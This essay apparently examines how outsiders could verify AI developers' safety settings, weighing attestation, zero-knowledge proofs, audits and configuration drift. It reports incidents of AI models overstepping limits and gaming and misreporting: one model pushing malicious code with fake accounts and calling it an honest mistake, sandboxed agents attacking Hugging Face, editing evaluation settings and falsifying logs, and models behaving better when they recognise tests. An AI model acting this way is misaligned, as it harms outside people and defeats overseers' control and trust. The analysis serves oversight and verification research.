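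Chuang and colleagues describe two remedies that some operators of enclave networks were already adopting. The first is to verify the hardware's location, so that users accept reports only from machines in secure data centres. The second, which is stricter, is to keep a list of approved individual chips in places known to be secure. Both work best when the developer rents its servers from a company with no stake in the result. A start-up using Amazon's servers, for example, would have trouble getting physical access to the chips. Google and Amazon, however, develop AI models and run their own data centres, so a secure location would protect the chips from others but not from the company being inspected.

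Apple's arrangement with Google partly solves this. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a ledger of all the Google hardware in the system, from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. It also describes attestation of the most sensitive components that depends on at least two independent manufacturers, so a stolen Intel key alone would not be enough to forge the evidence for them. For the servers it builds with its own chips, Apple photographs the components at high resolution during manufacturing, before sealing each server and activating its tamper switch. An outside observer monitors further checks when the servers reach the data centre.

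Schnabl and colleagues similarly suggest that audits could run on several manufacturers' enclaves, so that people can choose which result to trust. But every enclave would hold a copy of the weights and the test questions, and a single broken one could leak them.

All these remedies make cheating harder, but they bring back some reliance on people, such as the cloud company's guards or Apple's observer. How much this matters depends on whom the check is meant to catch. A rogue employee who edits a system prompt, or an engineer who installs a faulty update, has no stolen key, so attestation would expose the change. A company whose management has decided to cheat could assign a small team to obtain a key. Ansari rates none of the verification methods in the survey as adequate against a state with strong technical capabilities, which is the standard that hardware checks under a treaty would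 have to meet.

### Proof without a trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on who owns the chip, because the evidence is mathematical. The company first publishes a *commitment* to its model, a value similar to a hash, so that it cannot later swap the weights without detection. It then runs the model and produces a proof that the answer came from those weights. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

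Checking a computation has to be much easier than repeating it. Most of a neural network's computing time goes to multiplying grids of numbers called matrices, and there is a classic shortcut for checking the result. If a company claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, a checker can pick a random column of numbers *r* and compare *A* × (*B* × *r*) with *C* × *r*. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this check takes about three million steps, while the usual method of multiplying them takes about a billion.

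For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 5). The correct product has the rows (4, 10) and (10, 20), but the company claims that the last number is 21. If the checker picks *r* = (1, 1), then *A* × (*B* × *r*) is (14, 30) and *C* × *r* is (14, 31), which exposes the error. With *r* = (1, 0), both results would be (4, 10) and the error would go unnoticed. So the company must not know *r* when it makes its claim. If the checker chooses from a large enough range of numbers, a false claim has almost no chance of passing.

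Modern systems extend this kind of random check to an entire computation and hide the numbers involved. One type, the *zkSNARK*, produces a short proof that is quick to check. It needs no back-and-forth between the two sides because the company derives the random numbers from a hash of its own claims, and the company cannot control the hash's output to make a false claim pass.

Until recently such proofs were far too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on a model with seven billion parameters. A proof of one run took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check.

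The paper's own protocol is much faster because it is a spot check. The company commits to every step of the computation but reveals only the values along one path through the network. Committing takes about 6 milliseconds and checking takes about 12. But the proof is 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and it reveals some of the model's weights, which a zero-knowledge proof would hide.

In September 2026, Ansari still classed zero-knowledge proofs of inference as a research problem, meaning they were roughly five to ten years from use. Less than two months later, Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that it generates proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, at 110 tokens per second on a single Nvidia H100. The model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, which reduces the work.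 The prototype is open source, and its overhead is 70 to 95 times ordinary inference, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

Model size is therefore no longer the barrier it was in the spring, but few companies would pay 70 times as much for every answer. Proving a random sample may be enough. The company behind the assistant would have to log a hash of every answer, and an outsider would then pick one answer in 100 at random and demand a proof. Even if each proof cost 95 times as much as an answer, the proofs would add only about 95% to the total bill. If another model had secretly written a tenth of the answers, 30 such demands would expose the substitution about 96% of the time, because the company could not produce a valid proof for an answer that the committed model had not written.

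Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. To verify safety settings, a proof would have to cover the system prompt and any filters as well as the model. The system prompt is part of the model's input, so a proof could show that the input began with text matching a published hash. A filter is usually another neural network, and a proof could cover its risk score and the comparison with the 0.30 threshold. Each addition increases the computation needed for the proof, although a filter is normally much smaller than the model it protects.

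Other settings, such as web access, are not computations. A proof that the assistant calculated its answer correctly does not show that web access was off, because another program on the same server might have had a connection. Attestation is better suited to checking this, since it can identify all the software in the enclave. Ansari cites research that combines the two methods to reduce the computation the proofs require. Combining them could also limit the damage from a stolen attestation key. A dishonest company could still hide that it had turned on web access, but not that it had replaced the model.

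## The case against settings as the thing to verify

Even if attestation worked perfectly and a rival could confirm every entry in a developer's configuration record, a sceptic could argue that the rival had learned little about safety. A system can do serious harm while every declared setting is in force. The sceptic would rather test how AI systems behave, or make developers pay for the harm they cause, and leave the settings to the people who run the systems.

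### Safe parts, unsafe whole

Jin and colleagues warn that filters make mistakes, so proof that a guardrail ran is not proof of safety. Components that work well can also combine badly. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model may refuse harmful requests in a single chat but contribute to harm across several chats, or when software lets it use many tools in a row. The invented assistant that pays a firm's bills could fail in a similar way. Suppose it can read email, update the firm's address book and prepare payments for an employee to approve. A fraudster posing as the firm's landlord emails new bank details. The assistant updates the address book and prepares the rent payment, and the employee approves it after seeing a familiar name and the usual amount. An inspector could have confirmed that morning that the filter was on, web access was off and payments needed a person's approval,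 but the fraud would still have succeeded because the email was too ordinary for the filter to block and the payment looked normal to the employee.

### The systems nobody inspected

Auditors can easily end up examining what is most visible rather than what is most dangerous. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this mistake *portfolio blindness*. A frontier developer runs many systems, including research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor can correctly find that the best-known product is under control while a riskier system runs elsewhere in the company. Theft creates a similar gap, because a company may protect its public interface well but not its weights, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters.

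A company may not be able to give an auditor a complete list of its systems and their settings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, Anthropic found that it had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. An outside auditor, with less access and time, would have struggled to do better.

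### Meeting a requirement on paper

Once an agreement names a setting, a developer has a reason to satisfy the wording, whether or not that makes the system safer. Suppose an agreement requires the bill-paying company to keep its filter threshold at 0.30. The company then retrains the filter, and a kind of dangerous request that used to score 0.40 now scores 0.25. These requests now get through, even though the threshold is still 0.30. This can happen without dishonesty, since a team trying to reduce false alarms might make the same change.

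Descriptions of real filters leave the same gap. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that the model's cyber safeguards enforce the same policy as those on Opus 5, but with a temporarily wider safety margin while the company works to reduce false alarms. Someone who knew only that the policy was unchanged would not know how many requests either filter stopped.

Brundage and colleagues cite financial auditing as a cautionary example, because attention to procedure can distract auditors from company-wide problems. They would rather borrow from penetration testing, in which hired hackers look for unexpected weaknesses and combine them instead of working through a checklist.

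### Testing behaviour, or charging for harm

A behaviour test avoids some of these problems. If 8 of 200 dangerous requests get a useful answer, the result counts against the system whether the filter or the model's training was at fault. The developer can also choose the cheapest way to improve the result, including methods invented after the rules were written.

Legal liability would go further and leave the testing to the developer as well. A developer that expects to pay for any harm has a reason to choose sensible settings even for systems that no inspector has seen, so liability could help with portfolio blindness.

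Liability works badly for the largest accidents, however. Suppose a looser setting adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would cost the world $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion. But a company worth $50 billion cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $50 million, and it gains from the looser setting whenever the setting earns more than $50 million. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but some insurers have asked governments about excluding AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject those requests quickly.

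Liability doesn't remove the need to know the settings either. A court deciding whether a company had been careless would want to know which safeguards were on at the time.

### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven AI models. The models had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately chose two loose settings. Internet access was on so the models could download tools, and the developers' cyber classifiers were off so the institute could measure the models' full abilities.

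In 10 of the runs, a model acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of these were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs. The tenth was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the other five models did this in their combined 44 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by permitted means, then submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the test and used fake accounts to press the maintainer for approval. An outside developer warned that the code was malicious. Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake" and tried to add the code again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The maintainer never approved it. The institute's security team noticed unusual network traffic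 on July 28, three days after the first of these actions, and shut down all the runs within an hour.

UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, so there were few grounds to sue. Liability alone would have given Anthropic and the institute little reason to change anything, even though the institute concluded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented worse outcomes.

The incident also illustrates portfolio blindness. Mythos 5 was not on sale in this configuration, so an auditor who checked only Anthropic's public products would not have seen that configuration.

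### Same settings, different models

The institute gave all seven models internet access and no cyber classifiers, yet only two attacked anyone. That supports the sceptic, but the comparison is imperfect because the instructions varied between runs. Some instructions wrongly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, which may have pushed models towards forbidden routes.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a more careful comparison made for the institute. The researchers replayed the incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, giving each model a summary of the work so far. The cyber classifiers stayed off. An AI simulator without internet access produced the results of every action, so nothing the models did could affect the real world. The researchers varied only the model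 and how many facts they added, from none to 16, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even when it was given all 16 facts, but Claude Opus 5.5, released about two months after the incident, never did.

The researchers then wrote 100 new scenarios that gave a model a hacking challenge and might lead it to attack an outsider. As before, the classifiers were off and the internet was simulated.

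| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
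| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

With the same access and the same filters, then, the rate ranged from 0% to 60%. A rival who knew only these settings could not have predicted whether a model would attack. (The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because it ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.)

The last column shows that the two models scored zero for different reasons. Opus 5.5 held back mostly because an attack would be wrong, according to its written reasoning, while GPT-5.5 held back mostly because an attack looked too difficult. GPT-5.5 might therefore do worse with better tools or wider access.

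### What the settings changed

The same experiments also contain evidence in favour of verifying settings, because internet access determined whom Mythos 5 could hurt, though not what it tried to do. The model tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of the simulated runs, but endangered nobody because there was no internet connection. In the real test, which had a connection, it reached real people.

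Access restrictions also worked inside the simulation. In one run, Mythos 5's own restraint failed, but it gave up on its plan after finding that the network blocked outgoing email and that it could not get past the check for human users when opening a GitHub account.

A written instruction helped too, though less reliably. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary with the 16 facts, Mythos 5 continued its attack in 3 of 25 runs instead of every run. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The researchers note that such a rule would normally be in the system prompt or the user's request, where it might have a different effect.

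Neither the incident nor the replay can show whether Anthropic's cyber classifiers would have stopped the attack, because the classifiers were off in both. A pre-release assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra by SecureBio, which assesses AI models for biological risks, comes closer to testing a filter because it held the model fixed and changed the safeguards across several configurations. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that an early variant with OpenAI's biology classifiers off rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, while every variant with the full production safeguards refused them.

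So behaviour can change when either the model or its settings change, even if the other stays fixed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to both kinds of cause: a failure of operational security, and two faults in the models, namely biased reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

### When models recognise the test

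Behaviour tests would be conclusive if models behaved the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Anthropic suggests that better training may explain why the newer Claude models attacked less, XenoSpectrum reports. But the institute cannot rule out that they attacked less because they recognised the test. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models' reasoning did so much more often. UK AISI had the same doubt about earlier tests in which two other Claude models did not spontaneously sabotage safety research.

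Models appear to be recognising tests more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Anthropic looks for such awareness inside the model as well as in what it writes. For Mythos 5.2, its investigators linked test awareness to a specific choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic's system card gives little idea of how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

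A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the result holds more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised could understate its cheating by a factor of almost five.

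Tests of similar conduct can rank models in opposite orders. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test of whether models exceed their intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. In the institute's scenarios, Astra did worse, at 32% against Sol's 7%. The scenarios differed, and in 89% of the institute's runs Astra's reasoning included a statement that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network. Settings also matter, because OpenAI's figure for Sol is for the model without production safeguards, so it is weak evidence about the product that customers use.

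Asking a model about its behaviour is no substitute for observing what it does. In the replay, Mythos 5 often answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person, then continued the attack when it resumed the task. An outsider who tested it only with questions would have got a reassuring result.

A limit on access avoids this difficulty, because it works whether or not the model detects that it is in a test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) draws the same lesson, arguing that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and revised its test designs. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that most testing could resume.

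The limit has to actually be in place. In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its own transcripts, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given Claude access to the open internet. The false description may have made matters worse, since a model that treats its environment as a simulation has less reason to avoid actions that could hurt people.

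### Which settings are informative alone

A verified setting is most informative when it limits what a system can do. If a rival confirms that a model cannot reach the internet, send email or spend money, the rival has ruled out some kinds of harm from that system, however the model was trained, without having to measure how it behaves. The rival has learned nothing about the developer's other systems or about harm that needs no such access, such as bad medical advice.

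Human approval belongs in the same group, although it gives a weaker guarantee. Mythos 5 could not add its code to the project without the maintainer's consent, and the maintainer refused. The employee who paid the false landlord could also have refused, but lacked the information to see why refusing mattered. The protection depends on what the person sees and how much time they have.

Outsiders also need measurements of how well filters, refusal training, monitoring and written instructions work. Monitoring can be on and still miss an attack. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in an earlier incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

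The measurements should cover each safeguard separately, as in an audit that tests the system with the filter on and with it off. After SecureBio reported that GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused by itself, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

An agreement between developers could state limits on access, such as no open internet connection during hacking tests, and an inspector could check that they were in place. For a filter, the agreement could require a result instead of a threshold, such as blocking 95% of the dangerous requests in a set that the developer has never seen. The inspector would have to repeat that measurement whenever the filter or the model changed.

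## Is the setting that was checked the one in use?

The filter an inspector measures in March may differ from the one customers have in April, a problem called configuration drift. A finding can also be wrong on the day the inspector makes it. A company can show testers a special version, an employee can change a setting without permission, or a setting can fail to do what its name describes.

### How quickly an audit goes out of date

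Suppose a company makes an average of two material changes a month, at random times, where a material change is one that could alter the auditor's conclusion. At a rate of *r* changes a month, the chance that a configuration goes *t* months without a material change is e^(−*rt*). The chance that the audited configuration is materially unchanged is therefore about 63% after a week and e^(−2), or about 14%, after a month.

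The public record of Claude Fable 5 suggests a somewhat lower rate. Between June 9 and the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced five main changes to the model or its safeguards, a little less than one a month. There may also have been unannounced changes. At exactly one change a month, an audit would have a 37% chance of still being current after a month. Changes also cluster around launches and incidents, so an audit done just before a launch would go out of date sooner than the formula implies.

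Small changes in settings can greatly affect how well a model performs. In OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, GPT-5.6 Sol did far better at a set of unfamiliar games after the company changed two settings in the software around the model. One of the old settings had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Anyone who had tested the same model under the old settings would have badly underestimated its abilities.

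The certificates that Brundage and colleagues propose lapse after a material change, so a company could often be without a valid one. If auditors return every *T* months and material changes happen at random, *r* times a month on average, the company has a valid certificate for an average of (1 − e^(−*rT*))/(*rT*) of the time. The table assumes an audit every six months (*T* = 6).

| Changes a month that end the certificate | Chance it survives one month | Chance it survives six months | Share of time it is valid |
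|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | below 0.01% | 8% |
| 1 | 37% | 0.2% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 30% | 58% |

The last row shows how a company benefits if the certificate covers a range of configurations. For the invented assistant that pays a firm's bills, the certificate might require a filter threshold no higher than 0.30, web access off, and a system prompt that contains certain rules about payments. The company could then edit the assistant's tone as often as it liked. If only one change in ten falls outside the range, a company that makes two changes a month would average 0.2 a month outside it.

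Someone still has to decide whether a change falls outside the range, and the company has an incentive to say that it doesn't. Retraining a filter should suspend the certificate until someone measures the filter again, even if the threshold stays at 0.30. Software could report every changed hash to the auditor, who would then judge which changes matter.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its own safety reports under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal duties in the European Union and California. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company reconsiders the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. A configuration can change well within six months, so the protection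 depends mostly on these two triggers. Neither clearly applies when a company raises a filter's threshold, because that doesn't change the model's capabilities or integrations.

### A special version for the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the classic case of a product that behaved differently under test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had installed software in about 482,000 cars that recognised an official emissions test. The software used signals such as the position of the steering wheel, since nobody steers a car on a test bench. It ran the emissions controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Inspectors therefore reached the wrong conclusion about emissions on the road, even though their laboratory measurements were correct.

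Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by putting measuring equipment in cars and driving them. Volkswagen admitted what it had done after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 models. The European Union later added road tests to its laboratory tests.

The best-known case in AI involved less concealment. In April 2025, Meta released its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised second place on LMArena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The model that earned this place was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but many readers missed it. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. The downloadable version came 32nd when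 LMArena added it to the ranking.

A company could make the same substitution in a safety test as in a popularity ranking. Outsiders could examine the discrepancy in Meta's case because the company had published the released model's weights, but with a closed model they would have had nothing to compare.

A company can also have good reasons to give testers a special version, as when the UK AI Security Institute asks for a model without its cyber classifiers. Forbidding special versions would rule out some of the most useful tests. It would be better to publish each result with the hash of the model and configuration that produced it, and to have the company state whether customers get the same model and configuration. That statement could be false, but it would be specific enough to check through an auditor or remote attestation.

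The equivalent of a road test is an unannounced test through an ordinary account. This works against a company that treats known testers differently, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model may recognise a test from its content and behave differently even if, unlike Volkswagen's cars, it wasn't programmed to do so.

### Changes nobody approved

Early on May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok chatbot on X without permission. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, said the edit violated company policy and bypassed its review process. In February, xAI had blamed an employee for another unapproved edit, an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

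An inspector who visited xAI the day before the edit might have correctly found that the prompt was acceptable and that xAI had a written procedure for reviewing changes.

After the May incident, xAI published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share files along with a history of changes. In July 2025, readers could see the company add a line encouraging politically incorrect claims, then remove it after Grok had posted antisemitic messages. But xAI blamed those messages on an update to code elsewhere in the system, which had been live for 16 hours. The published prompts therefore gave outsiders a useful history of one setting but didn't cover everything that shaped Grok's answers. Because xAI published the prompts voluntarily and could stop updating them, anyone relying on them should first check the date of the latest change.

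A company can also rewrite an ordinary history of changes. A *hash chain* makes this detectable because each entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose entry 15 records a new system prompt for the bill-paying assistant. If the company later alters that entry to hide the new prompt, the entry's hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 16. The company could recalculate every later entry too, so it has to give outsiders the latest hash each day. Rivals could hold these hashes without learning anything about the settings, and an inspector could later check the full log against them.

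The chain protects only what enters the log. If an engineer can change the live prompt without going through the logging software, the log will be intact but won't match the prompt in use. The servers should therefore reject any configuration whose hash is not in the log, and the logging software should reject any entry that lacks the required approvals. An employee would then have to defeat the software to make an unapproved change, whereas xAI's employee apparently only had to skip a procedure.

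A company could require two people to approve loosening a setting but let one person tighten it alone, so that an engineer can act quickly in an emergency. Someone should still review the change afterwards, because a stricter setting is not always safer.

### Isolation that did not hold

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran the AI agents in *sandboxes*, environments meant to isolate each agent from the internet and from the other agents, but the isolation failed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. Many had been trying to cheat because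 OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks.

The agents got out through a shared internal service that supplied them with software. It was a deliberate exception to the isolation, because the agents needed the software for their work. A configuration record that read "direct internet access: off" would have accurately described what OpenAI intended.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows how long the isolation had been unreliable.

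| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents in training reach the internet, and an internal team notices some of the forbidden access |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken control of the shared service, and begin repairs |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume |
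| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 19 | A security tool raises an alert about activity on OpenAI's own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and stops the tests |

OpenAI stopped the tests eight weeks after the first sign of trouble. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

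Continuous monitoring is the usual remedy for settings that fail unnoticed, but the June 27 alert shows that detection alone isn't enough. A firmer rule would stop the work after any alert about isolation until a named person signed off on restarting it. The choice of test also matters, because a simple hourly attempt to open a web page from inside the sandbox might have been blocked every time, and the isolation reported as intact, even though the agents had found an indirect route.

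OpenAI now uses its strongest models to look for such routes. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published in October, lists what the models found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. This tests the effective setting much better than a web request does, though a later model may find a route that today's models missed.

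OpenAI wrote that on July 19 five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on its research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026). Rules about which employees may edit a setting don't stop an agent that has obtained the credentials to edit it. The settings have to be on a system the agents cannot reach, and changing them should require something besides credentials, such as a physical key held by an employee.

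Logs are vulnerable in the same way. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, they had falsified some entries, though only on a small scale. A hash chain would have preserved the false entries along with the true ones. The recording software therefore has to run outside the agents' control, and an inspector should compare records from separate sources, such as an agent's transcript and the network traffic.

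METR's findings come from two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI. They had over a thousand very long transcripts to analyze and had to leave much of the work to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13, which excluded July 19, the day agents changed the settings. METR also did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report, so outsiders have only the company's account of that day.

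### Checking the 35-second halt

OpenAI has since made much more specific claims about containment. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documents should be required before a frontier training run continues. The company said it aspires to develop these into full safety cases, which are comprehensive arguments from evidence like those in aviation.

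OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on November 18. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now trains frontier models without an internet connection, behind three layers of isolation. It also monitors all the output of frontier models in research. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the software alerts security staff and stops the job automatically.

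A system called Control Room stops the jobs. When a person or a monitor decides to stop a job, Control Room receives the job's identification number. The next time the job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model finds that the job no longer has permission and refuses. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions for a short time before checking them again. Researchers don't have to build a stop button into their own programs. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, reports that the software also refuses requests if Control Room breaks down or someone switches it off or tampers with it. That protection covers all frontier research, and OpenAI is extending it to other research.

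OpenAI's *Control Room* counts the 35 seconds from "a decision to intervene", and reaching that decision can take much longer than the halt. On September 20, an agent in training used a misconfigured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to look into it three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reports. The timings don't show how much of that delay came from deciding to stop the job and how much from stopping it. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and blocked the route in two independent layers.

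These claims are precise enough for someone with inside access to test them as follows.

| OpenAI's claim | What an outsider without access can check | A test with inside access |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training has no internet connection | Nothing | Have skilled attackers look for a way out from inside a training job |
| Output stops within 35 seconds of a decision | Nothing | Choose running jobs at random, order a halt and time it |
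| Output stops if Control Room fails | Nothing | Switch Control Room off during a drill |
| OpenAI monitors all frontier output in research | Nothing | Plant harmless violations in random jobs and count the alerts |
| OpenAI investigates every failed safeguard and discloses it where appropriate | Only the cases it has published | Compare the published cases with the internal incident log |

An inspector would not need to run many drills. If the inspector tried to halt 59 randomly chosen jobs and all of them stopped in time, a failure rate above 5% would be unlikely. At a 5% failure rate, the chance of 59 successes in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The drills would interrupt expensive work, but OpenAI could resume the jobs afterwards. The assessors now working inside the company would be well placed to run the drills if their terms allowed it.

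A rival would also want to know whether OpenAI keeps running these measures. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives an idea of how much computing they use, which is a lot for a company short of computing power. OpenAI did not say at that point how much of its computing it monitored. If it later monitored only a sample, or used a weaker monitor that needed less computing, no customer would notice. Even the full system has limits, because it relies partly on reading the models' reasoning, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's motives.

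### When there are no outside users

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and that only a few employees used. They were being tested without the cyber safeguards, system prompts and automatic reviews that protect OpenAI's products, so even a perfect audit of ChatGPT would have revealed nothing about the agents.

Verification is hardest for *internal deployment*, a company's use of a model inside its own organisation, whether or not it ever releases the model. Without a public account, outsiders have nothing to test, and no penalty can make up for that. The temptation to depart from the setting that was checked may also be greater than with a public product. A company that lets its internal agents act without waiting for approval can speed up its own research, and no customer will see the difference.

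OpenAI treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and release. According to 日本時事新聞, models at this stage leave the isolated environment and can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. It reports that it tests the models first, applies the same cyber and biological misuse classifiers as in its public products, and monitors all output from frontier models. As a rule, employees who use its coding agent must also switch on a tool that reviews risky actions. There may be exceptions, and an outsider would need the records to know how many.

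Tests before internal use cannot replace those records. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in new ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. An auditor who had seen only the original test results would have had the same false confidence as the company.

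Much therefore depends on what employees notice and report. Under OpenAI's disclosure policy, any employee can propose an incident for publication, but an internal safety group settles disagreements. METR has called for independent investigations of serious incidents to establish, among other things, which models were involved and which safeguards were active. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could provide the basic facts sooner. Investigators could find out which safeguards were active much more quickly if they had a log of internal configurations that nobody could rewrite, provided it covered the system involved.

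To find systems missing from the log, an auditor could start with Control Room, which OpenAI says is connected to every research job that asks a model for output. The auditor could add up the computing time of the jobs listed there and compare the total with the time the company's chips were busy. Training, maintenance and customer services would explain much of the difference, and the auditor would ask the company to account for the rest.

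## Can auditors be independent, and who acts on their findings?

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company monitors its own models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outsider assesses it too. An independent committee of the company's board then receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

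The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met members of Trump's AI task force. Each company agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed only that they "will aim" to have their board committees meet by January 31.

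Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that the accord has no clear penalties, that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the companies must monitor, and that no audit has a completion date. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and keep its promise even if the auditor never finished.

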